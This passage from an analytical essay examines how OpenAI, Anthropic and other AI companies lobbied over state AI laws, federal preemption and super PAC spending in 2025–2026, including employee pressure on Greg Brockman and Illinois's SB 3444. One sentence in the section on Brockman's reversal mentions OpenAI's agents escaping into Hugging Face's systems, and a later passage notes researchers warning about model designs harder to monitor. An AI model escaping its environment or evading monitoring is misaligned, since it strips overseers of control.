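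OpenAI had moved further from binding rules. Altman had proposed federal licences in 2023, and Kwon had argued in 2024 that the federal government rather than the states should regulate frontier models. Lehane kept Kwon's objection to state laws but asked for no federal duties. The election may explain much of this, since the new administration had signalled a hands-off approach to AI (Insurance Journal, 2025) and would have received a proposal for licences poorly.

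Lehane (2025) repeated the request on 27 October, after SB 53 had become law, in a submission mostly about electricity for data centres. He asked the White House to work with Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety and security for companies that partnered with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's new name. But he praised the states as "laboratories for democracy" on matters such as child safety and workforce training.

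Some of the October requests probably came from staff who test models. Lehane asked for assurance that export rules would not obstruct safety tests involving chemical and biological weapons, and for legal immunity for companies that test their child safety protections under strict controls. Such changes would let developers test more but would not require them to. Lehane credited no colleagues, so it is unclear what policy researchers or internal governance staff contributed.

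Other developers made similar requests in March. Meta asked for preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", and Google asked for preemption together with a national framework for frontier models. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption. However, Anthropic's membership fees helped fund TechNet, a trade association that suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Anthropic's own lobbyists would soon oppose a similar policy.

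### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. It went well beyond the preemption OpenAI had proposed in March, since it was not limited to frontier safety and offered no federal testing in exchange. Public Citizen estimated that the clause would override more than 200 state laws. Because Senate rules required the clause to affect the budget, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied it to $500 million in new broadband funding.

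Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that the ban was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that companies had largely left the lobbying to trade associations. Fred Humphries, who ran Microsoft's US government affairs, did publicly warn of "50 conflicting approaches" to AI safety. American Edge, a group funded by Meta, told reporters it was spending seven figures on advertisements.

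A tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, not the big tech companies. The lobbyist said those companies wanted it too, but feared that asking for it outright would look greedy. If so, their government affairs staff shared Andreessen Horowitz's goal but disagreed about tactics.

OpenAI's public role was modest. Lehane supported preemption on LinkedIn. Altman said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that some regulation was still needed, but that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess". He also doubted that detailed rules written over several years could keep up with the technology.

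Albergotti reported that by late May Anthropic's lobbyists were urging members of Congress to vote against the bill. He expected this to make little difference, because preemption already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts. On 5 June Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times. According to Quartz, he called it "far too blunt an instrument" and said that in ten years "all bets are off". He found the motives behind it "understandable", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. But he wrote that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He wanted Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

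Amodei was therefore objecting only to preemption without a replacement. He had also been open to federal rules in theory in his 2024 letter to Newsom. Anthropic had no earlier recorded position on preemption to reverse. The lobbying became public before the article appeared, but that does not show that the lobbyists persuaded Amodei, since he may equally have sent them.

### Who defeated it

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the moratorium, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during a night of voting, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz had been negotiating the terms until shortly before the vote, and almost every senator who had favoured the moratorium must have voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

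Opponents of the ban included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. More than 140 civil society groups and the conservative House Freedom Caucus also objected. Republican leaders could lose only three of their senators' votes on the tax bill, and at least four Republican senators told Bloomberg they had reservations about the ban.

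The senators' reasons had little to do with Anthropic's. Amodei had stressed how fast the most powerful models were advancing. Blackburn wanted to protect children and a Tennessee law against AI using musicians' voices without permission. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* later attributed the defeat to opposition among Republicans, whose own White House regarded Anthropic as an obstacle.

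Anthropic's staff therefore deserve little credit for the result. Amodei's article made it harder to claim that the whole industry needed the ban, which may have reassured a few undecided people, but the governors and attorneys general would have objected without it.

Staff and lobbyists who supported the moratorium can claim more credit for how far the clause got, since even some opponents had not expected it to survive the Senate's budget rules. But their campaign may have backfired. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the push for it made it harder for national Democrats to speak out against state AI bills, as Pelosi had done against SB 1047.

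### The regulatory capture charge

By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress again, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next month. In October, Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI posed no threat to humanity. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

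Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulators. Sacks seems to have meant that Anthropic wanted rules it could afford and smaller rivals could not. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* had made that argument in June, predicting that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had opposed a single amendment to Trump's bill and still preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. He said it had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He noted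 that the law exempted companies below its revenue threshold and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

Amodei had the stronger argument about start-ups, because SB 53 largely exempted them and so could do little to crush them. Sacks's claim about the states was also weak, because Lehane had counted those 781 bills six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Clark had criticised New York's bill. SB 53 did suit Anthropic commercially, because complying cost it less than it cost some rivals. But that doesn't prove Anthropic endorsed the law for commercial reasons, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Sacks also came from a wealthy part of the technology industry with interests in the outcome.

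The dispute continued in August 2026, when Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei answered that he favoured "rules of the road" that would leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

### The executive order of December 2025

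In November 2025 Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, led an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, signing an order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

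Trump could not repeal state laws by himself, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most onerous laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models, which could displace state rules like those in SB 53. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, would draft a law to preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI.

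Lehane's October submission, which was addressed to Kratsios, had also left child safety to the states. The overlap may be a sign of OpenAI's influence, but the White House had a more obvious reason to leave the subject to the states, because Blackburn had objected to the moratorium partly over child safety. The order gave the companies only part of what they wanted, since state laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or the state backed down.

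xAI used that route. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked the law entirely, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. For this one law, a lawsuit with federal backing took less than three weeks to achieve what lobbyists had failed to get from Congress in a year. It required lawyers and an executive willing to sue, and nothing is known of what xAI's policy staff thought.

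### The House draft and Anthropic's condition

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another order, suggesting that developers give the government their newest models for a 30-day review before release. This resembled the voluntary testing that Lehane had offered in March 2025, but the companies did not get relief from state laws in return. The next day Altman went to Congress with proposals that included mandatory review of models. By then OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" and had developed around two Illinois bills.

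Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to write and carry out plans to address risks before releasing new models, and would have to report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would also protect AI whistleblowers.

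Obernolte said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but then backed the moratorium, which offered no federal rules to replace the state laws. He had since spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The draft's federal duties probably reflect what Trahan would accept more than any company's lobbying, although the state laws already included safety frameworks and incident reports.

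Six days later, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for regulating frontier developers, Anthropic (2026) said the federal law would have to match or exceed the framework's strongest measures. Even then, it said, the law should displace state law only on the particular functions it covered.

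| Proposal | State laws overridden | What companies would owe in return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that take part | Nothing binding |
| Moratorium, as the House passed it | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Risk plans and incident reports |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Only those covering the same functions as the federal law | Duties at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals |

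The House draft would probably have failed Anthropic's test, since Anthropic's proposals included ways for a government agency to stop dangerous deployments. Anthropic and OpenAI also took opposite positions on liability. OpenAI's Lehane had wanted liability protection as a reward for cooperating with the government. Anthropic wrote that complying with federal rules should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law.

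Anthropic was now asking for more than it had a year earlier, when Amodei proposed only a federal transparency standard. The framework lists no individual authors, so the change can't be traced to particular staff. The company's relations with Washington had also deteriorated. The Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). That dispute may have made Anthropic less willing to rely on federal officials alone. But state AI laws would not have protected it from the Pentagon, so the dispute doesn't explain the framework's specific terms.

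### Why OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied in opposite directions

OpenAI's government affairs staff asked for relief from state laws on frontier models, while Anthropic's worked to keep the states free to pass them. They differed even though such a law would have imposed much the same duties on both companies. Through 2025, the two also sold similar products, published safety frameworks and spent about $3 million each on federal lobbying.

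Differences between the staff explain little of this. Lehane came from Democratic politics in the Clinton era, but asked a Republican administration to limit state regulation. Anthropic had hired policy staff from both parties. As an executive, Lehane may well have designed OpenAI's bargain himself. But Kwon had already argued against state regulation in 2024, so OpenAI's opposition began before Lehane's submission.

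State consumer laws were probably not Lehane's main target, though they may have worried him. The preemption he specified in both submissions covered only laws on frontier models, and in October he was content to leave child safety to the states. Still, OpenAI had a commercial reason to oppose a wider range of state laws. It had more than 400 million weekly users in March 2025, most of them consumers, which exposed it to laws on children, deepfakes and many other subjects. It would have benefited greatly from a ten-year moratorium, and Lehane's complaint in March about all 781 state bills fits that commercial explanation.

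Anthropic had commercial reasons both for and against defending state AI laws. Albergotti thought that its stance might help it recruit researchers who cared about safety. Anthropic could also bear the burden of state laws more easily than some rivals, an advantage that weaker laws would have reduced. But it was angering the administration that had awarded it a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By June 2026 it was also asking Congress to leave state liability in place while preparing to go public, a time when most companies try to reduce their legal risks.

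The chief executives' views fit the companies' behaviour best. Amodei had warned the Senate about catastrophic risk in 2023, and he argued against the moratorium under his own name. Altman had gone from proposing licences to doubting that legislators could keep up. At both companies, the lobbying matched the direction of the chief executive's public statements. This is not conclusive, because policy staff often help write what a chief executive says and may have come up with some of Amodei's and Altman's arguments.

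Google had internal governance staff and still asked for preemption, so having such staff does not by itself lead a company to defend state laws. Policy research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic may have argued about preemption internally. If anyone at OpenAI said that voluntary testing was too little to offer in exchange for protection from a law like SB 1047, it has not become public.

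## OpenAI staff and the super PAC Leading the Future

In August 2025, technology investors and executives who wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws launched Leading the Future to influence who sat in Congress. This was eight weeks after the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium from the tax bill. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but cannot give to candidates. OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, was one of its largest donors. Over the next year, some of OpenAI's researchers organised against it.

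### What Leading the Future campaigned for

The super PAC started with $100 million in promised backing. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly candidates of both parties in state and federal races, and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that had spent heavily to defeat critics of cryptocurrency. Leading the Future's two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, had both held senior roles at Fairshake, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

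The launch announcement named several backers, but nearly all the money came from two sources. The super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026 (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million of it. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $50 million (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*).

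Leading the Future has affiliated super PACs and a sister nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. In 2025 the network ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him, while groups that favoured safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting him. He narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June.

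Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesman, denies that it opposes all regulation and says it wants a strong national framework. That may be sincere, but with no national framework in place, a campaign to defeat one of the RAISE Act's authors was a campaign against the binding rules that did exist, whatever its donors hoped Congress would do later. It was also a warning to other state legislators that a similar bill might make them targets. By mid-2026 the super PAC had endorsed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

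### The disputed link to OpenAI

Public filings list no donations from OpenAI itself to Leading the Future. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million in 2025, and the super PAC said they would give another $25 million between them in 2026, for a total of $50 million. Brockman has always described the gifts as personal. But according to Obsolete, he also told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which makes it harder to treat them as unrelated to the company.

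The other link was Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. The Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in early conversations with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs about promoting industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane helped set up the super PAC. Lehane says that he has had no part in running it since it launched and has given it no feedback. People in AI policy also believe that he chose Vlasto as its co-leader. Transformer asked OpenAI and Leading the Future about this, and neither confirmed nor denied it.

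Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted a Transformer reporter on 3 May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with the super PAC's two leaders, who fund his group. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Hunt said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the network's decisions.

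If the Brockmans' money went to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant its president. That would fit both denials, and there is no record of a company payment to contradict them. It still doesn't help OpenAI much, because it would mean that someone running part of the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's and believed it bought some influence.

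Congressional offices apparently also assumed that Leading the Future spoke for OpenAI. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as Roon objected that the super PAC and the company's global affairs team held opposite views on some issues. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional staff routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what the super PAC wanted. If Kasten is right, an OpenAI lobbyist who told a senator's office that the company supported a safety law would have had to compete with advertisements that Brockman had helped fund.

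### Complaints from February to June 2026

The first reported complaints date from February 2026. Some employees accepted that OpenAI had to engage with politicians but thought Brockman's donations went beyond what the business needed, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, a retelling of a WIRED report. The donations they objected to included $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, so their discomfort was not only about AI regulation. Brockman acknowledged the disagreement and said the company had never had universal consensus.

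Lehane sent staff a memo that month explaining why OpenAI would not fund political action committees or 501(c)(4) groups. He told Hadas Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. The policy was reasonable, but it left Brockman's donation as the most prominent political money associated with OpenAI. Lehane said he had no control over how Leading the Future spent it.

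By May, the super PAC's methods were also causing trouble. Journalists and the watchdog Midas Project had found that a contractor for Build American AI used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics, and that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. At a meeting that month, which Transformer described as tense, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. They had also complained to his team about some of the company's policy decisions, including its support for SB 3444, an Illinois bill on AI developers' liability.

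Brockman said in an interview in May that he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, citing The Wall Street Journal). On 28 May he publicly rejected claims that OpenAI was funding the group (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*).

On 1 June OpenAI's Jason Kwon previewed a public statement for employees. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs or candidates, that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also wrote that groups lobbying on AI should avoid astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion.

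Most of the facts in the statement were not new, since Lehane had announced the policy on donations in February, but its public criticism of the super PAC's tactics went further. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, pointed out that people could now show the statement to congressional staff. However, it did not mention Lehane's part in founding the group. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. One account mocked people who feared AI, and another posed as one of them and posted violent imagery.

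The argument inside OpenAI continued after the statement. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, followed the next ten days through internal Slack messages, which included a warning that researchers might leave for Anthropic. On 11 June Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

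OpenAI's president made no public announcement. The New York Times revealed the message on 30 September, so for more than three months Leading the Future's opponents, and perhaps some of its allies, could still expect him to give another $25 million.

### Employees fund the other side

A week after Brockman's message, a rival super PAC called Guardrails Alliance launched with backing from technology workers and unions. Constantin (*Guardrails Alliance*, 2026) described it as a $5 million effort to counter the money behind pro-AI candidates. WIRED reported in July that seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000.

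Most of that, $200,000, came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. Wolfe, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, all researchers, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. He also gave $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores and $14,000 to Scott Wiener's congressional campaign. In total, people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate, Manny Rutinel.

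These sums are tiny beside the Brockmans' $25 million, and a large gift from one engineer shows little about what his colleagues think. The donors' jobs are more informative. The named donors were technical staff, as were Wolfe and Jain, who criticised the super PAC publicly. None of the named critics worked in government affairs, policy research or internal governance. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the most generous donors among OpenAI's workers backed the candidate the company president's super PAC was trying to defeat.

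The technical staff were pressing Brockman and the global affairs team, so they were pushing towards regulation against colleagues who work on policy. Policy researchers may also have objected, in private or in the Slack discussion, but no report names any who did.

### Why Brockman stopped giving

The best evidence that staff influenced Brockman is his own message to them, in which he explained the decision partly by its effect on them. A person familiar with the decision told Lovely that employee pressure was part of it, but that Brockman also had his own concerns about the campaign against Bores. His remark in May about the group's spending supports the second claim, though employees had been complaining for three months by then and may have influenced his view.

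Leading the Future told the Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. It had not arrived by the end of March, so the Brockmans were already late well before the meeting with Lehane or the June messages. The February complaints may have been one reason for the delay, though donors delay payments for many reasons. The events of May and June can explain only why the late payment was later cancelled.

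Others also claimed credit. Guardrails Alliance attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that "the pressure is working" and that progressives had made the super PAC toxic, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Both had an interest in crediting pressure for the reversal. OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public gave its executives another reason to avoid political embarrassment. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems cannot explain the reversal, because it happened in July, after Brockman had told staff of his decision.

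Staff pressure probably led Brockman, who was already hesitant, to stop. The concession was easy because OpenAI did not have to accept any law or delay any product, and Brockman saved $25 million. By contrast, OpenAI kept opposing SB 1047, which would have created duties for it, even after some of its staff had signed a letter backing the bill.

The decision also did little to stop Leading the Future. The Brockmans are not known to have asked for their first $25 million back. The super PAC ended June with $31.5 million in cash after transferring $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In October it was still spending to influence at least 48 congressional races. Brockman's earlier gift drew new criticism that month because he had just signed the White House pact on AI safety while the super PAC was backing candidates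 who opposed "heavy-handed" rules.

### Anthropic's and Meta's political money

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million company donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs. It said it did not want to "sit on the sideline" while governments developed AI policy. By October, it had given at least $40 million.

Anthropic had already opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, so the gift did not reflect a change of position that its staff could have caused. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the associated super PAC, and Anthropic's employees gave too. Pho and Waldron describe workers and executives there as closely aligned. This agreement makes staff influence hard to detect, because employees may have persuaded the executives years earlier or joined a company whose politics they already shared. Anthropic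 also had its usual commercial reason to want such rules.

Meta put $65 million into super PACs and then took back $25 million. The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million in July and August 2026, and a California super PAC returned $3 million in August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. Nothing public suggests that Meta's employees had asked for them.

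| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose decision | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, of $50 million pledged | Their own | Stan |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 | Their own | Fearn |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million by October 2026 | The company's | Rozen |
| Meta | Several super PACs | $65 million, less $25 million returned | The company's | The Daily Beast |

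Meta's refunds weaken the case that staff pressure was decisive at OpenAI. Two large donors to pro-industry groups withdrew within three months of each other, and only one is known to have faced an employee revolt. Leading the Future also reported no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a spokesman for another early backer, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving to it. They mostly blame the group's misreading of voters, who wanted AI regulated, but also think Brockman and Lehane underestimated how angry OpenAI's staff would be. Both explanations could be true, and Brockman did make his decision before Meta's first refund.

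### Why researchers can bargain

A threat to leave works only if the employer would struggle to replace the person and believes they could find another job. Top AI researchers meet both conditions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also let them speak freely on X, where rivals' recruiters can easily find their complaints. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

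The mention of Anthropic in the Slack messages made the threat more credible. An OpenAI researcher who moved there could do similar work for a company whose politics they preferred, and OpenAI would lose an expert to its closest competitor. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, although he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised its safety practices too.

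OpenAI's staff had used the same threat in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that employees signed a letter saying they might follow him to a new research team at Microsoft, and that some, including Brockman, had already gone. Altman was back within days. A large part of the workforce had joined that threat in support of their chief executive, whereas the researchers of 2026 were opposing their own president. But Brockman had seen from the employees' side how quickly a threat of mass departure could change a decision at OpenAI.

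Policy staff are probably in a weaker position than researchers. A former congressional aide is valuable to a developer, but Washington has many of them, and the developer can keep training models while it looks for another. Public dissent is also riskier for policy staff. A researcher who criticises the company's politics on X can still run experiments, but a lobbyist can hardly present a position to a senator after publicly attacking it. If policy staff resign, the company loses their contacts and knowledge, but a rival doesn't gain a better model. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI's policy staff, could only argue for SB 1047 from outside.

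Policy staff instead have access. Lehane's post let him take part in the conversations that led to Leading the Future without having to threaten anyone, while researchers had to complain for months to get a public statement that partly disowned the super PAC.

Politicians and officials in Washington have noticed the researchers' influence, and some resent it. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. An OpenAI spokesperson gave them less credit, saying that the company had a lot of internal debate but that the growing capabilities of its technology ultimately drove its policy positions.

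Even researchers who are hard to replace can be fired. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The company said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute its account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In their last months at the company, they had pressed for more cooperation on safety across the industry and warned colleagues about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. Those designs are among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, and a dispute over them involved its products far more directly than Brockman's donation had.

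## Illinois's two AI bills and OpenAI's change of position in 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's employees were objecting both to Leading the Future and to the company's support for SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. By mid-May OpenAI had disowned the bill's central provision and endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315. By September it was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, a large change from eighteen months earlier, when it had offered the White House only voluntary testing. The causes of this change are hard to separate because several events that could have influenced the company happened within a few months of each other.

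### The safe harbor in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on 4 February 2026. The bill concerned "critical harm", meaning that an AI model had caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from either someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

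Under the bill's safe harbor, a developer would not be liable for critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a short report on the model's risks. It could skip both documents if it did not expect the new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

Suppose a developer makes a careless mistake that its protocol does not cover, and someone uses its model to make a nerve agent. If the attack injures 99 people, they can sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law, but if it injures 100, the safe harbor blocks the same claim. The bill removed liability only for the worst disasters, where the threat of a lawsuit would otherwise be greatest.

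In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind usually does not matter when its activities are highly dangerous. She thought intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

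The bill's sponsor described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", and parts of it closely resembled what OpenAI's Chris Lehane had already requested elsewhere. A developer with a similar protocol would count as compliant if it accepted the EU's Code of Practice or let a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had done both, and Lehane had proposed almost the same rule to California in August 2025. In March 2025, he had proposed to the White House that developers receive liability protection in return for cooperating with federal testers.

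### OpenAI and Anthropic take opposite sides

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, which cites a Wired report of 9 April. Quartz reported that she argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework. Jamie Radice, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

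SB 3444 did address the patchwork problem. It would have accepted compliance with another state's similar rules and lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it. But a state can copy its neighbours' rules without granting immunity, as Illinois soon did.

Anthropic announced its opposition in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Munis that a good transparency law should not give developers "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He was exaggerating slightly, since the bill would still have left reckless developers liable. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and to report dangerous incidents. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

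Fernandez defended a view that Anthropic's government affairs staff had held since at least 2024, when Hank Dempsey proposed that developers with defective protocols share liability for a catastrophe. There is no sign that Fernandez had to persuade anyone at the company. It is unclear how much his team's lobbying hurt SB 3444, because the experts Munis interviewed already thought the bill unlikely to pass. Illinois had been strict about AI before, banning AI therapy in 2025.

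### Niedermeyer's second testimony

In mid-May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and could help states align with national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

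This is hard to accept, because the safe harbor was the core of the bill. SB 3444 required publication only as a condition of immunity, so without the safe harbor almost nothing would have remained to support. One reader of Transformer's article objected that OpenAI had testified for a bill containing the safe harbor and was now presenting its silence on that provision as neutrality.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed during the fight over SB 53, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that the company's approach to state laws before SB 315 had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard". That description would fit a badly judged endorsement, explained away afterwards, better than a deliberate silence. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI's, but he praised its new position in the same interview.

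Niedermeyer presented both positions, about five weeks apart, so her own opinion of the bill probably explains little of the change. Someone with more authority must have approved it. Lehane, who ran her department, is the most likely person, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision or who argued for it.

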